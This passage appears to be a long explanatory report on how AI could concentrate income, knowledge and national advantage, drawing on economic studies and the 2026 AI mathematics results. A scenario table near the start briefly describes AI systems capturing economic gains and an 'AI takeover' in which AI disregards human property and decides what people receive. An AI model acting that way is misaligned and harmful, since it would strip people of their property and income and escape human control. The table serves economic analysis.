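The income that workers lose goes to the owners of capital, so its effect on inequality depends on who those owners are. In a simple illustration, the richest 1% own 35% of capital and earn 10% of all labour income. Their share of total income is

35% × capital share + 10% × labour share

With a capital share of 40%, the richest 1% receive 14% of all income from capital and 6% from labour, for a total of 20%. If the capital share rises to 90%, they receive 31.5% from capital and 1% from labour, for a total of 32.5%, even though they own the same fraction of capital as before. If their holdings also grew to half of all capital, they would receive 46%. If they owned only 10% of capital, equal to their share of labour income, they would get 10% of all income however far the labour share fell.

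People who live on wages alone do much worse than these figures suggest. The labour share has fallen from 60% to 10%, so total income would have to grow sixfold to keep average pay the same.

Ownership is already very unequal. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) cite United States coefficients of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. They expect ownership of AI to be even more concentrated.

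Their model separates AI software from physical capital, which includes chips and robots. Physical capital and thinking complement each other, but either people or AI can supply the thinking. They assume that AI grows faster than human thinking and that, without new policies, each kind of asset stays as unequally distributed as it is now. The outcome then depends on whether AI still needs people.

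| Scenario | What drives it | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a tool | AI is useful only alongside human thinking | Labour keeps a stable share, and inequality returns towards its old level |
| Partial automation | AI does some essential tasks alone, but others need people | The same, after a longer rise in inequality |
| Transformative AI | AI can do every essential task alone | Labour's share falls to zero, and nearly all income goes to owners of physical capital |
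| Dual economy | AI systems control their own income but respect human property | Growth speeds up, but AI systems capture the gains |
| AI takeover | AI systems disregard human property | AI systems decide what people receive, which could be nothing |

Workers do so well under partial automation because those who are still needed become scarce relative to everything else. They all move into the tasks that AI cannot do, and their pay rises with the rest of the economy. If AI can also do the last few essential tasks, labour's share of income falls to zero.

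Under transformative AI, the owners of AI software also end up with a negligible share of income. Software can spread to all the available hardware, so chips and robots become the bottleneck and their owners collect the income. This would hardly spread the wealth, because five companies already own most of the world's AI compute. It would, however, favour Google and Microsoft over developers that rent their compute, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. AI developers could still earn a great deal for a period.

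Market power, which Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave out of their model, could change this result. A developer with the only adequate model could charge much more than its costs, even if the software cost little to copy. Korinek and Stiglitz show that innovators earn surpluses of this kind when few others can enter the market. When many can enter, competition removes the expected surplus, although a few lucky firms still become very rich. The division of income among developers, hardware owners and customers therefore depends partly on how many frontier developers there are. Governments could redistribute any of this income through taxes, transfers or shared ownership.

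### Smooth and sudden transitions

A worker who loses a job at 50 may care little about long-run wages. Restrepo compares two ways of reaching AGI. In one, software is ready first and compute is scarce, so firms automate a task only when they have enough compute to make it worthwhile. Total wages rise steadily, and workers have time to move out of each task as AI takes it over.

In the other case, compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better software. Each time AI becomes able to do a new task, they automate it at once and employment in it drops. People whose work AI cannot yet do may earn large wage premiums, but these disappear once AI can do their last remaining task. The current chip shortage makes the smoother path more likely for expensive uses of AI, but a cheap model that suddenly became able to do a common office task could still cause an abrupt drop in employment.

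Korinek and Stiglitz give two reasons why people might stay unemployed instead of moving to new jobs at lower pay. Employers may keep wages above the level at which everybody could find work, because employees work less hard if they think a pay cut is unfair. Old jobs may also disappear faster than people can retrain, relocate and find new ones. Their example of this second problem is the Great Depression. Rapid progress in agriculture meant that farms needed fewer people, farm incomes collapsed, and rural families could not borrow enough to move and learn city trades. Falling demand from the countryside then hurt the cities too.

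As labour's share of costs falls, companies have less to gain from inventions that save labour and more to gain from those that save capital, which could slow automation. Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that this would be enough to stop machines from fully replacing people, because the remaining wage bill might still be well worth eliminating.

### Fewer openings for young people

So far, AI has not caused mass unemployment in the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied records from the payroll company ADP for a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. The economists sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could affect, and tracked employment from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

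Total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

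This gap opened because employers hired fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI. Departures from those jobs fell at least as much as elsewhere, so they don't explain the gap. Most of the people affected were never hired, so a count of layoffs would miss them. Base pay has barely changed. Firms that stop training beginners may later run short of the experienced staff whom AI does not yet replace.

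The best evidence that AI is partly responsible comes from how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on conversations with Claude to separate occupations where people mostly hand tasks to AI from those where they mostly work alongside it. Young people's employment fell in the first group and was flat or rising in the second. The gap remains when technology firms are excluded, and it kept growing long after interest rates peaked. High interest rates and remote work would not naturally produce this pattern.

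Education is the main complication. Young people's employment growth differed by 18 percentage points between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI. Adjusting for how many graduates work in each occupation halved the gap to 9 points. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work reduced it to 8, too small to distinguish reliably from zero in this sample. Part of the gap may therefore reflect a poor job market for young graduates in general. But AI is particularly good at the written knowledge that colleges teach, so adjusting for graduates may also remove some of AI's effect.

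Exposed and unexposed jobs had also begun to diverge before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The ADP data over-represent large firms and exposed occupations, and national surveys show a smaller gap. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the economists' own summary, finds that this discrepancy is mostly in education, health care and public administration. The economists call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect. AI probably explains some of the 19%, but possibly well under half.

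Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) and Tucker (2026), both cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, also found fewer people entering entry-level roles. Hyman and colleagues (2026) found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated Californians in jobs exposed to AI. In the ADP data, hiring rates have fallen since 2022 at all ages and even in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that a general slowdown is also contributing. Such a slowdown hurts young people most because they depend on new openings.

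Research on overall employment and pay is more mixed. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) cites one study that linked AI adoption to lower employment across American local labour markets. Another found that chatbots spread quickly but had only small effects on earnings and hours in their first years.

### The falling American labour share

American workers' share of income is at a record low on two official measures. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports Commerce Department figures showing that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income that quarter. This puts 2026 on track to be the first year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* gives the share for businesses outside farming.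 The two measures cover different parts of the economy, so the gap between them does not show how much workers' share changed from one quarter to the next.

Most of the decline in labour's share, including most of the decline since 2000, came well before ChatGPT existed. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) puts labour's share on the business measure at 66.2% in late 1960 and mostly between 54% and 57% since 2010. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) gives 63.9% for early 2000, from an older edition of the statistics.

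The latest fall in labour's share of US income also has explanations other than AI. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that output grew by 1.7% in the second quarter with only 0.3% more hours of work, while pay roughly matched inflation or fell slightly behind it. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, who was interviewed for the article, attributes the productivity gains mainly to a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending and cautious hiring after the pandemic. But he also thinks that AI is concentrating profits in fewer firms and that labour's share could keep falling below 50%.

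The missing jobs for young people are too few to explain much of the decline in labour's share. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and a little over half of them were in the exposed occupations. If those jobs had grown as fast as the others, total employment would be about 1.2% higher. Even if AI had taken over all that work and the missing workers would have earned average pay, labour's share would have fallen by only about 0.6 percentage points.

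AI could still reduce labour's share of income without reducing employment, by raising profits faster than pay. Owners would spend part of the extra income replacing chips that quickly become obsolete, so their net gain would be smaller than the fall in labour's share. National totals cannot separate AI's effect from the decline in labour's share that began earlier, but comparisons between places with more and less AI might. Growiec and colleagues cite one such study, by Minniti and colleagues (2025), which found that AI development had lowered labour's share across European regions.

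## How AI could create monopolies on knowledge

The owners of AI could also gain control over what other people know and can find out. A knowledge monopoly exists when a few actors have exclusive control over the means of producing or using important knowledge. A company that gives up one form of monopoly may keep another.

### Findings, tools and answers

The most familiar form of monopoly on knowledge is control over findings. A company can keep a discovery secret or patent it, which means publishing it in return for an exclusive right that lasts about 20 years. A company can also control the models, compute, laboratories and data that researchers use to make discoveries. AI developers also have some control over what people learn when they ask AI a question, including whether they hear about a discovery at all.

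An AI developer can publish results while closely guarding the best model it used to produce them. If the model finds a proof, for example, a million people can read it almost for free, but nothing in the proof would let them rebuild the model. Publishing the proof attracts customers and staff and lets outsiders confirm that it is right, whereas publishing the model's weights would give competitors a tool for making the next discovery.

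### Rikap's theory of intellectual monopoly

The economist Cecilia Rikap uses the term "intellectual monopoly" for the concentration of knowledge and other intangible assets in a few large digital companies. In her account, much of these companies' knowledge comes from universities and start-ups that depend on them, and the companies turn it into assets they alone control. Google, Microsoft and Amazon help create this dependence by giving innovators cloud credits, which are allowances of free computing. The innovators build their work on one company's systems and find it hard to leave when the credits run out.

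A company could publish hundreds of papers and still hold this kind of monopoly over a field if other researchers needed its computers to do the next piece of work. Because the theory doesn't require secrecy, it is easy to apply to AI, but it can also be stretched too easily to fit any outcome.

The theory would be wrong about AI if researchers who used a large company's models generally kept the rights to their discoveries and most of the income from them, and could switch suppliers without losing much. Switching already looks fairly easy, since many of Anthropic's customers seem to have moved to OpenAI within one quarter. Who gets the income is harder to judge, because few discoveries made with current AI have had time to earn money.

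### Turning workers' knowledge into an asset

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) deals with more everyday knowledge, such as which of a shop's customers always buy peppermint ice cream. In 1945, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners could never gather all such knowledge, because it is scattered among millions of people and much of it is hard to put into words. He concluded that the people on the spot had to make the decisions.

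Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens two obstacles to central control. It can learn workers' know-how from sales records, transcripts and recordings of people at work, and turn it into a form that a head office can store and copy. It can also process much more of this information than human managers can.

Their model compares a head office that owns every site with local managers who own one each. If local knowledge can't leave the manager's head, the manager should own the site. An owner who learns the neighbourhood's tastes can profit from them even after falling out with head office, and so has more reason to learn. Once AI can copy that knowledge, central ownership produces more if

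λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

N is the number of sites, and K is the number that head office can keep track of. When head office runs the sites together, a manager's extra effort produces λ times as much. Without this coordination, the effort has its ordinary value, and α is the fraction of that value the manager could achieve alone.

In a chain of 100 cafés with α = 0.5, if head office can keep track of only 50, coordination must make the managers' effort about three times as productive to guarantee that central ownership wins. If AI lets head office keep track of all 100, an improvement of about 50% is enough. The formula assumes that all managers are identical, and central ownership can sometimes win even below these thresholds.

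*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) describes another way for workers to lose their knowledge. When AI lets senior staff do more on their own, firms hire fewer beginners, so fewer people learn the job's unwritten skills by working beside senior staff. In Ide's model, firms automate more of this early-career work than is good for society. If the senior staff then retire without successors, the AI that learned their skills might be the only remaining source of them.

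Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Their early evidence comes mostly from shops. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to direct when each branch mixed dough and handed out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. Single-site businesses' share of American retail fell from about half to a third between 1977 and 2007. These changes came long before current AI, and cheaper transport or imports could also explain much of the growth of chains. The examples show that central control can follow from better information, but they are weak evidence of how often AI will have that effect.

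AI can also spread knowledge from central offices to local businesses. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, points out that a franchise's head office often holds the marketing and supply-chain knowledge that is hardest to copy, while its local branches follow a manual. A café owner with good AI could forecast demand and manage stock without joining a chain. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI performed as well as teams without it in an innovation challenge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can spread this way, but expect central ownership to prevail wherever a business's sites depend heavily on one another.

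The two sides therefore make different predictions about the industries that adopt AI fastest. If small firms in those industries gain market share and branch managers make more of their own decisions, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are wrong. Goldfarb's case depends on small firms being able to get good models, which he thinks is likely if several developers keep competing. His case would be weaker if the release of models were restricted.

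### What the mathematics results show

AI solved many famous mathematical problems in the autumn of 2026. These results are a useful test of who controls discovery, because their release dates are public and outsiders can check the proofs. Many of the proofs have a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. But a monopoly is unusually hard to maintain in mathematics, because nobody can patent a theorem and most mathematicians need no laboratory.

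| Result (2026) | AI used | What was published | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 372 open problems, 6 October | Unreleased OpenAI model | 722 manuscripts, with Lean files for many proofs | Anyone able to run Lean, where files exist; otherwise specialists |
| Riemann hypothesis, 20 November | Claude, used by an Anthropic mathematician | 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page note | Anyone able to run Lean on a large enough computer |
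| VP ≠ VNP, 23 November | Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, separately | Two papers with Lean files | Anyone able to run Lean |
| Minimum spanning trees, 23 November | GPT-6.2 Astra, which the public can buy | A paper | Specialists |

OpenAI began training the model behind the October results on 28 August. On 21 September, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* revealed that the model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems and that staff were discussing how to tell mathematicians. The company published most of the results two weeks later. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* lists the accompanying material, which includes ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the compute it used and statistics on the problems it attempted.

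OpenAI had taken advice on the release from AGMAI, an independent group of nine mathematicians who accept no payment for the work. OpenAI had first approached some of them about forming an advisory board for the company, but they and OpenAI agreed to set up a separate group instead. Its members can publish their recommendations, but they have no power to decide anything at any AI company, and OpenAI alone decided when the rest of the field would learn what its model had found.

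Once the model existed, each discovery took little compute. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that the average result took as much compute as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of OpenAI's chatbot, and that most results came from a single prompt to one agent. That average excludes failed attempts. In *Open No More*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) notes that the model solved under 10% of the problems it received, so it must have attempted more than 3,700. If failed attempts used as much compute as successful ones, each solution took the equivalent of over 30 hours of ChatGPT Pro, which is still very little for a problem that specialists had failed to solve for years. Outsiders could not do the same in October because they did not have the model.

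By late November, researchers could do similar work with a commercially available model. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. For decades, computer scientists had looked for a non-random method of finding one in time proportional to the network's size. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted such a method on 23 November. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three researchers checked the argument, simplified it and published it under their own names.

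Another paper from that month, *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), acknowledges help from two versions of Astra with some of its proofs, and the paper's Lean files are public. Both papers count against the strongest version of Rikap's theory, that the supplier captures what its users discover. The researchers still depend on a company's model for their next result, though competition between OpenAI and Anthropic gives them some protection.

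The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is weaker evidence of open access. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, proved it with Claude. The announcement doesn't say which version of Claude Alpöge used, so the proof doesn't show that an outsider could have done the same with a model on sale. Alpöge also had to ask Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about announcing it.

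However, publication did help a competitor. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Alpöge's timeline, which begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends with the finished proof on 16 November. Anthropic built on its main rival's work within six weeks. In principle, any mathematician could have used the published result, but those with strong AI were best placed to do so quickly.

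Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November and OpenAI released its own later that day, which shows how close the two companies are. The theorem states that the permanent, a quantity calculated from a table of numbers, takes more than a polynomial number of additions and multiplications to compute. Anthropic's bound is slightly stronger, at 2 to the power of a multiple of (log n)^(4/3), according to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026); Aaronson gives OpenAI's exponent as 5/4 instead of 4/3. If one company had kept its proof secret, the secret would have lost nearly all its value within hours.

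These cases include only what the companies chose to publish, so they can't show how much the companies are withholding. In late November, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Every call* that he knew the AI companies would soon release a major breakthrough in the theory of code-breaking, but could not discuss it on the record. He expected no imminent danger to the encryption people now use. Delaying publication of a code-breaking method may be sensible, since attackers could exploit it before anyone had replaced the old systems. But outsiders can't independently tell whether a company is delaying for safety or for profit.

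### Checking a proof without understanding it

Outsiders could check the Riemann proof quickly. Alpöge released it on 20 November as 175,187 Lean files, with no conventional paper. Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he finished checking them all by the next day on computers at the University of Waterloo. He ran the check with Claude Code, an Anthropic programming tool, but the verdict came from Lean's own checking program and a second, independently written one, so it did not depend on trusting Claude. Rubinstein published his scripts so that anyone could repeat the work.

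Understanding the proof is taking much longer. Alpöge admitted not having mastered much of the mathematics involved. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with help from Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, but it assumes thirteen essential steps without proof. A far shorter Lean version, of about 76,000 lines, appeared on 25 November. It makes the proof easier to study, but that much code is still hard to read.

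One of OpenAI's October results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many problems even a slightly better approximation than the standard one is extremely hard to compute. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, found the paper so badly written that "it's impossible to read it without AI help", as her husband quotes her in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). When she asked Astra to explain part of the argument, it pieced together an answer from claims scattered throughout the paper.

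In that case, the finding was public and its proof had passed a computer check, yet one of the leading experts still needed the developer's AI to understand it. Lean, which can confirm that a theorem is true, can't check whether a chatbot's explanation of the theorem is accurate or complete. A developer could in principle leave out an idea that would help its competitors, and a reader who couldn't follow the original would be unlikely to notice. Readers who can ask several companies' models, as Rubinstein did, are more likely to catch such an omission. Better writing would help too, and OpenAI has promised to improve it.

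The same dependence could affect which questions scientists study. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) used a language model to identify research that relied on AI. They found that scientists who used AI had more impact, while science as a whole concentrated on a narrower range of topics. Their data predate the agents of 2026. The narrowing might continue without anyone deciding to steer research if many scientists asked the same few models what to work on next, because the models' tendencies would then influence whole fields.

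### Which scientists can use the best AI

*Charting a Course for AI in Science*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, cites a global survey in which the share of researchers using AI in their work rose from 37% in 2024 to 58% in 2025. Only 27% felt they had adequate training, so many may be getting less out of the same tools than their better-trained colleagues.

Wide use of AI can hide unequal access, because surveys of use count a researcher with a free chatbot the same as one with a hundred agents. OpenAI reported in November that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. At that rate, one researcher would use up an academic group's $100,000 annual AI budget in about 42 days. OpenAI presumably pays less than list price to run its own models, which increases its advantage.

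AI use also varies between fields, according to the European Commission's research service, the JRC. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, argues that scientists need new ways to access AI agents.

Building frontier models is much more concentrated than using them. Five companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Universities' share must be far smaller than the remaining 29%, which also includes governments and all other companies, among them cloud providers and AI developers. Universities can rent more compute, but they would be bidding against companies that spend tens of billions of dollars a year. They could realistically study and adapt frontier models, but would probably be unable to train competing ones.

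Universities have more leverage in fields that need experiments. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that if AI makes scientific reasoning abundant, researchers will have to choose carefully how to use compute and laboratory time. Google's Co-Scientist, for example, uses competing agents to rank biomedical hypotheses, but human experts chose which ones to test in the laboratory. If laboratory time limits research, a hospital or university with good facilities has something that AI developers need. This advantage would shrink if the developers bought or automated enough laboratories of their own.

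### Whether central control slows discovery

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (2025) that concentrated control would waste much of AI's potential. Central direction can work well when everybody knows what to improve, but badly when nobody knows which new approach will succeed. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, but its centrally run electronics industry fell behind Silicon Valley, where many firms tried different ideas. By 1980, Japanese car workers were 17% more productive than American ones, but Japanese industry had concentrated on refining existing processes and lost ground when innovation moved to software.

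Simple arithmetic supports part of this argument. If each approach to a problem has a 10% chance of working, and ten laboratories independently try different approaches, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65% (1 − 0.9^10). A single laboratory that spends the same money on one approach still has only a 10% chance, unless the extra money improves its odds. It could fund all ten approaches itself, but the same few managers would choose them and might share blind spots.

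The historical cases are less conclusive. The Soviet Union differed from the United States in many ways besides how it organised research, and a private company that competes for customers has better reasons to abandon a failed idea than a Soviet ministry did. Frey's preferred remedies are also specific to markets. He wants governments to limit the non-compete clauses that stop employees from joining or starting rival firms, and to resist rules that protect established companies. He credits American competition policy, such as the breakup of the telephone company AT&T, with opening the computer industry to newcomers.

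Frey also doubted that larger language models would produce breakthroughs, since a model trained on the books of 1633 would have reproduced the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. The mathematics results count against this. Moshkovitz described the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture as inventing "a completely new bizarre code", which goes beyond repeating the consensus. But a model working on mathematics gets unusually clear feedback about whether an unorthodox idea works. In fields where tests are slow and ambiguous, the case for having many independent judges is stronger.

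Some problems need a single large effort. In *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, Pushmeet Kohli (2026) describes how Google DeepMind pursues "root node" problems, whose solutions open up many other lines of research. One was predicting the shape a protein folds into. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved it, and the company made the predicted structures free to search. Kohli works at Google DeepMind and has an interest in defending large corporate laboratories, but AlphaFold is a good example of concentrated resources producing something that scientists everywhere could use. It also relied on decades of measurements that other scientists, many of them publicly funded, had placed in an open archive.

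Splitting a frontier training budget among ten laboratories would probably leave each with a model well behind the frontier. A few organisations could instead build the models while many independent groups decided how to use them, much as astronomers share a large telescope. The spanning tree result came about roughly this way. But a committee of scientists usually allocates telescope time, whereas a company sets the price and terms of access to its model and can change both. The aim of a public research commons would be to give scientists access that didn't depend on a company's terms.

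## How the gap between countries could widen

Most countries have no company that builds frontier models, so foreign companies and governments will decide whether their people get the best AI, and on what terms. This could widen the gap in average income between countries, as the Industrial Revolution did. In 1800, income per person was about 5 times as high in Britain as in Mali, and it is now about 25 times as high, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026). The gap grew even though industrial technology eventually reached both countries.

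The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) also compares AI to the Industrial Revolution. It describes how the American government is trying to secure "AI dominance", partly by exporting American technology. Exports spread the use of AI but not its ownership, so a country could use AI heavily and still fall further behind the country that owns it.

### Owning compute and hosting it

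The five companies that own most of the world's AI compute are all American, though some of their chips are in data centres abroad.

A country that hosts a data centre gains construction work, some permanent jobs and tax revenue, but the owner chooses who can rent the chips and keeps most of the profit. Having chips nearby also doesn't guarantee access to a good model. When the United States barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two best models in June 2026, the order applied wherever they lived, so a local data centre would not have given them access.

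China is the main rival to the United States. About 37% of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. China also receives nearly 70% of the world's AI patents, though patent counts are a poor measure of importance. Few other countries could compete. EconoTimes' *UN Official Warns Unequal AI Access Could Deepen Global Inequality* reports the World Bank's view that building frontier models is not a reasonable near-term goal for most developing countries, which should instead adapt existing tools to local needs.

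Much of the insecure, low-paid work of preparing data for AI already takes place in the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, as O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) note in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. A few companies in rich countries capture most of the value.

Countries that don't own advanced AI could still gain industry from it. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States. American AI would be most valuable when combined with them. For example, it might show workers in a German factory how to build better robots. If several AI companies competed for the factory's business, its owners could keep most of the gains, but an AI company with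 no competitors could charge enough to take most of them. The first robots would also be in Germany and could build the next generation there. However, American companies might eventually buy the factories, and Germany would then host the industry without owning it.

### Where the profits are taxed

Suppose a bank in a country with no AI developers spends $100 million a year on staff. It replaces them with an AI service bought from abroad for $40 million a year. The bank's annual profit rises by $60 million, and $40 million leaves the country each year. The country's total income rises only if the former staff earn more than $40 million a year in their next jobs. If only one foreign developer could do the work and it charged $90 million, the former staff would have to earn more than $90 million.

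The price of the service also affects the government's revenue. If the government takes 15% of wages and 25% of profits, it loses $15 million in tax on the old wages. When the service costs $40 million, tax on the bank's extra profit replaces all of that. When it costs $90 million, the tax on the bank's extra profit is only $2.5 million, and the developer's own government may be able to tax much of the rest of the savings. Competition that lowers the price therefore protects other countries' tax revenue as well as AI developers' customers.

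*Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) predicts that a few very successful firms, based in a small number of powerful countries, will serve the whole world. Within one country, a government can tax the people who gain from a new technology and compensate those who lose. No institution can do this across borders, and governments care mainly about their own citizens. Competition authorities in the firms' home countries also have little reason to protect foreign customers. The paper proposes a global tax regime that would let each country tax digital transactions within its borders.

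Developing countries find it hard to collect taxes because much of their economy is informal, meaning it operates outside official records. Digital technology can help. For example, tax officials have always struggled to learn what taxi drivers earn, but a ride-hailing app records nearly every fare.

### When cheap labour no longer attracts factories

Over the past half-century, the most successful way for a poor country to become richer has been to make cheap goods for export. Factories provided jobs, foreign currency and tax revenue, and their workers and managers learned skills they could use to make more complicated products. Korinek and Stiglitz recall that advisers once told South Korea to specialise in growing rice. It industrialised instead, and much of East Asia succeeded the same way.

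This strategy depends on richer countries wanting to buy what cheap labour produces. Korinek and Stiglitz show how AI could weaken that demand even as it makes the world richer. Their model uses a simple formula for world output:

Y = K^α × L^(1 − α)

K is capital, including the skills of educated workers, and L is unskilled labour. Labour receives a share 1 − α of output Y, so the wage is (1 − α)Y/L. In this model, a poor country has only labour to sell, so the wage determines how many imports its exports can buy (its terms of trade). An invention that lets capital do more of the work raises α.

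Suppose the world has two units of capital per worker in the model, and α rises from 0.4 to 0.5. World output grows by 7%, but the wage falls by 11%, so a country with only labour loses 11% of its income. A country gains more on capital than it loses on wages if it owns more than about 47% of the world average capital per worker. Countries below that level become poorer in absolute terms.

With ten units of capital per worker, the same invention would raise output by 26% and the wage by 5%. Labour would then be so scarce relative to capital that saving labour would greatly increase output. Even when the wage falls at first, it can recover as people invest more, provided that land and natural resources don't become scarce. But a country that spends its export earnings on food may be unable to wait for wages to recover. Korinek and Stiglitz describe a crowded country that sells textiles and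 imports much of its food, where a lasting fall in textile wages could leave workers unable to afford enough to eat.

The same reasoning applies to countries that export natural resources. If AI helped the rest of the world use less oil, the climate would benefit, but oil exporters could afford fewer imports. Exporters of rare-earth metals might do much better.

Office work that poor countries do for foreign customers may be at risk before factory work. Lechuga López and Lara (2026) argue in *The Invisibility Hypothesis* that AI can replace routine office work early because the work is already digital and standardised, while many physical jobs are safe until robots become cheap and reliable. A garment factory might therefore keep its workers longer than a call centre, but its owner would have a reason to move production nearer to customers once robots could sew.

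The effect of automation also depends on a country's age structure. China's working-age population is shrinking, so many of the workers whom machines replace can retire, but African countries with fast-growing populations need many new jobs every year. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that these countries look for growth in farming and services as well as manufacturing, and choose technologies that make workers more useful. They also expect the shift to renewable energy to need many workers. None of these options has yet made as many countries rich as manufacturing exports have.

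### Which countries can put AI to work

A country can benefit from foreign AI if enough of its people and firms learn to use it well. In *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, Fan and Nguyen (2026) studied how people in different countries used Claude between January 2025 and February 2026. Their index measures how concentrated the value of this use was across occupations. Developing countries scored close to 1, meaning a small group of professionals produced almost all of the value. High-income countries averaged between 0.4 and 0.5, and use was broadening in many of them. It broadened more slowly in countries where English is not an official language.

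Fan and Nguyen value the time that AI saves at $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of GDP. That implies a total GDP of about $79 trillion, so the estimate probably leaves out about a third of the world economy. The data also cover only one company's product, so if people in poorer countries mostly use cheaper or free models, their use of AI could be broader than the index suggests.

Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF working paper, estimate how much countries would gain over ten years. They start with an assumed productivity gain in one benchmark country and adjust it for every other country:

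productivity gain = benchmark gain × (preparedness × exposure, relative to the benchmark country) × access

Exposure, the share of workers in jobs that AI could greatly affect, is about 60% in advanced economies, 42% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries. Preparedness is an index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. China scores 0.64, and most low-income countries score below 0.4. Access is the same for everyone in the main scenarios. The economists then put these productivity gains into a model of global trade and investment.

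| Countries | Extra GDP after ten years, high case | Extra GDP after ten years, low case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies, including Britain, Canada and Japan | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| EU and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging markets in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Emerging markets in Asia, including Russia | 3.0% | 1.0% |
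| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |

In percentage terms, the United States gains twice as much from AI as low-income countries, but the relative income gap barely changes. If American income is 5.4% higher and a poor country's is 2.7% higher, the ratio between them grows by only 2.6%. When Cerutti and colleagues assume that low-income countries and emerging markets other than China have half as much access to AI, those countries lose about another percentage point of GDP. Raising preparedness to the level of the best-prepared country in each group offsets only part of the gap.

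These effects are small because the economists assume small productivity gains, at most 4.3% over ten years in the United States. They chose that number before the AI agents of 2026 existed, and their model leaves out unemployment and AGI. The ranking of countries is probably more reliable than the size of the gains, and it agrees with other work. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025), an OECD paper, warns that poorer countries may benefit less because they have few knowledge-intensive services. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, from the Bank for International Settlements, finds larger short-term gains where workers are more skilled and digital infrastructure is better.

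*The Macroeconomic Consequences of AI* (Yusuf, 2025), written for the United Nations Development Programme's report on a possible "next great divergence", argues that countries with advanced digital infrastructure and money to invest are better placed to benefit from AI. Yusuf also points out that earlier technologies transformed economies without necessarily raising labour productivity.

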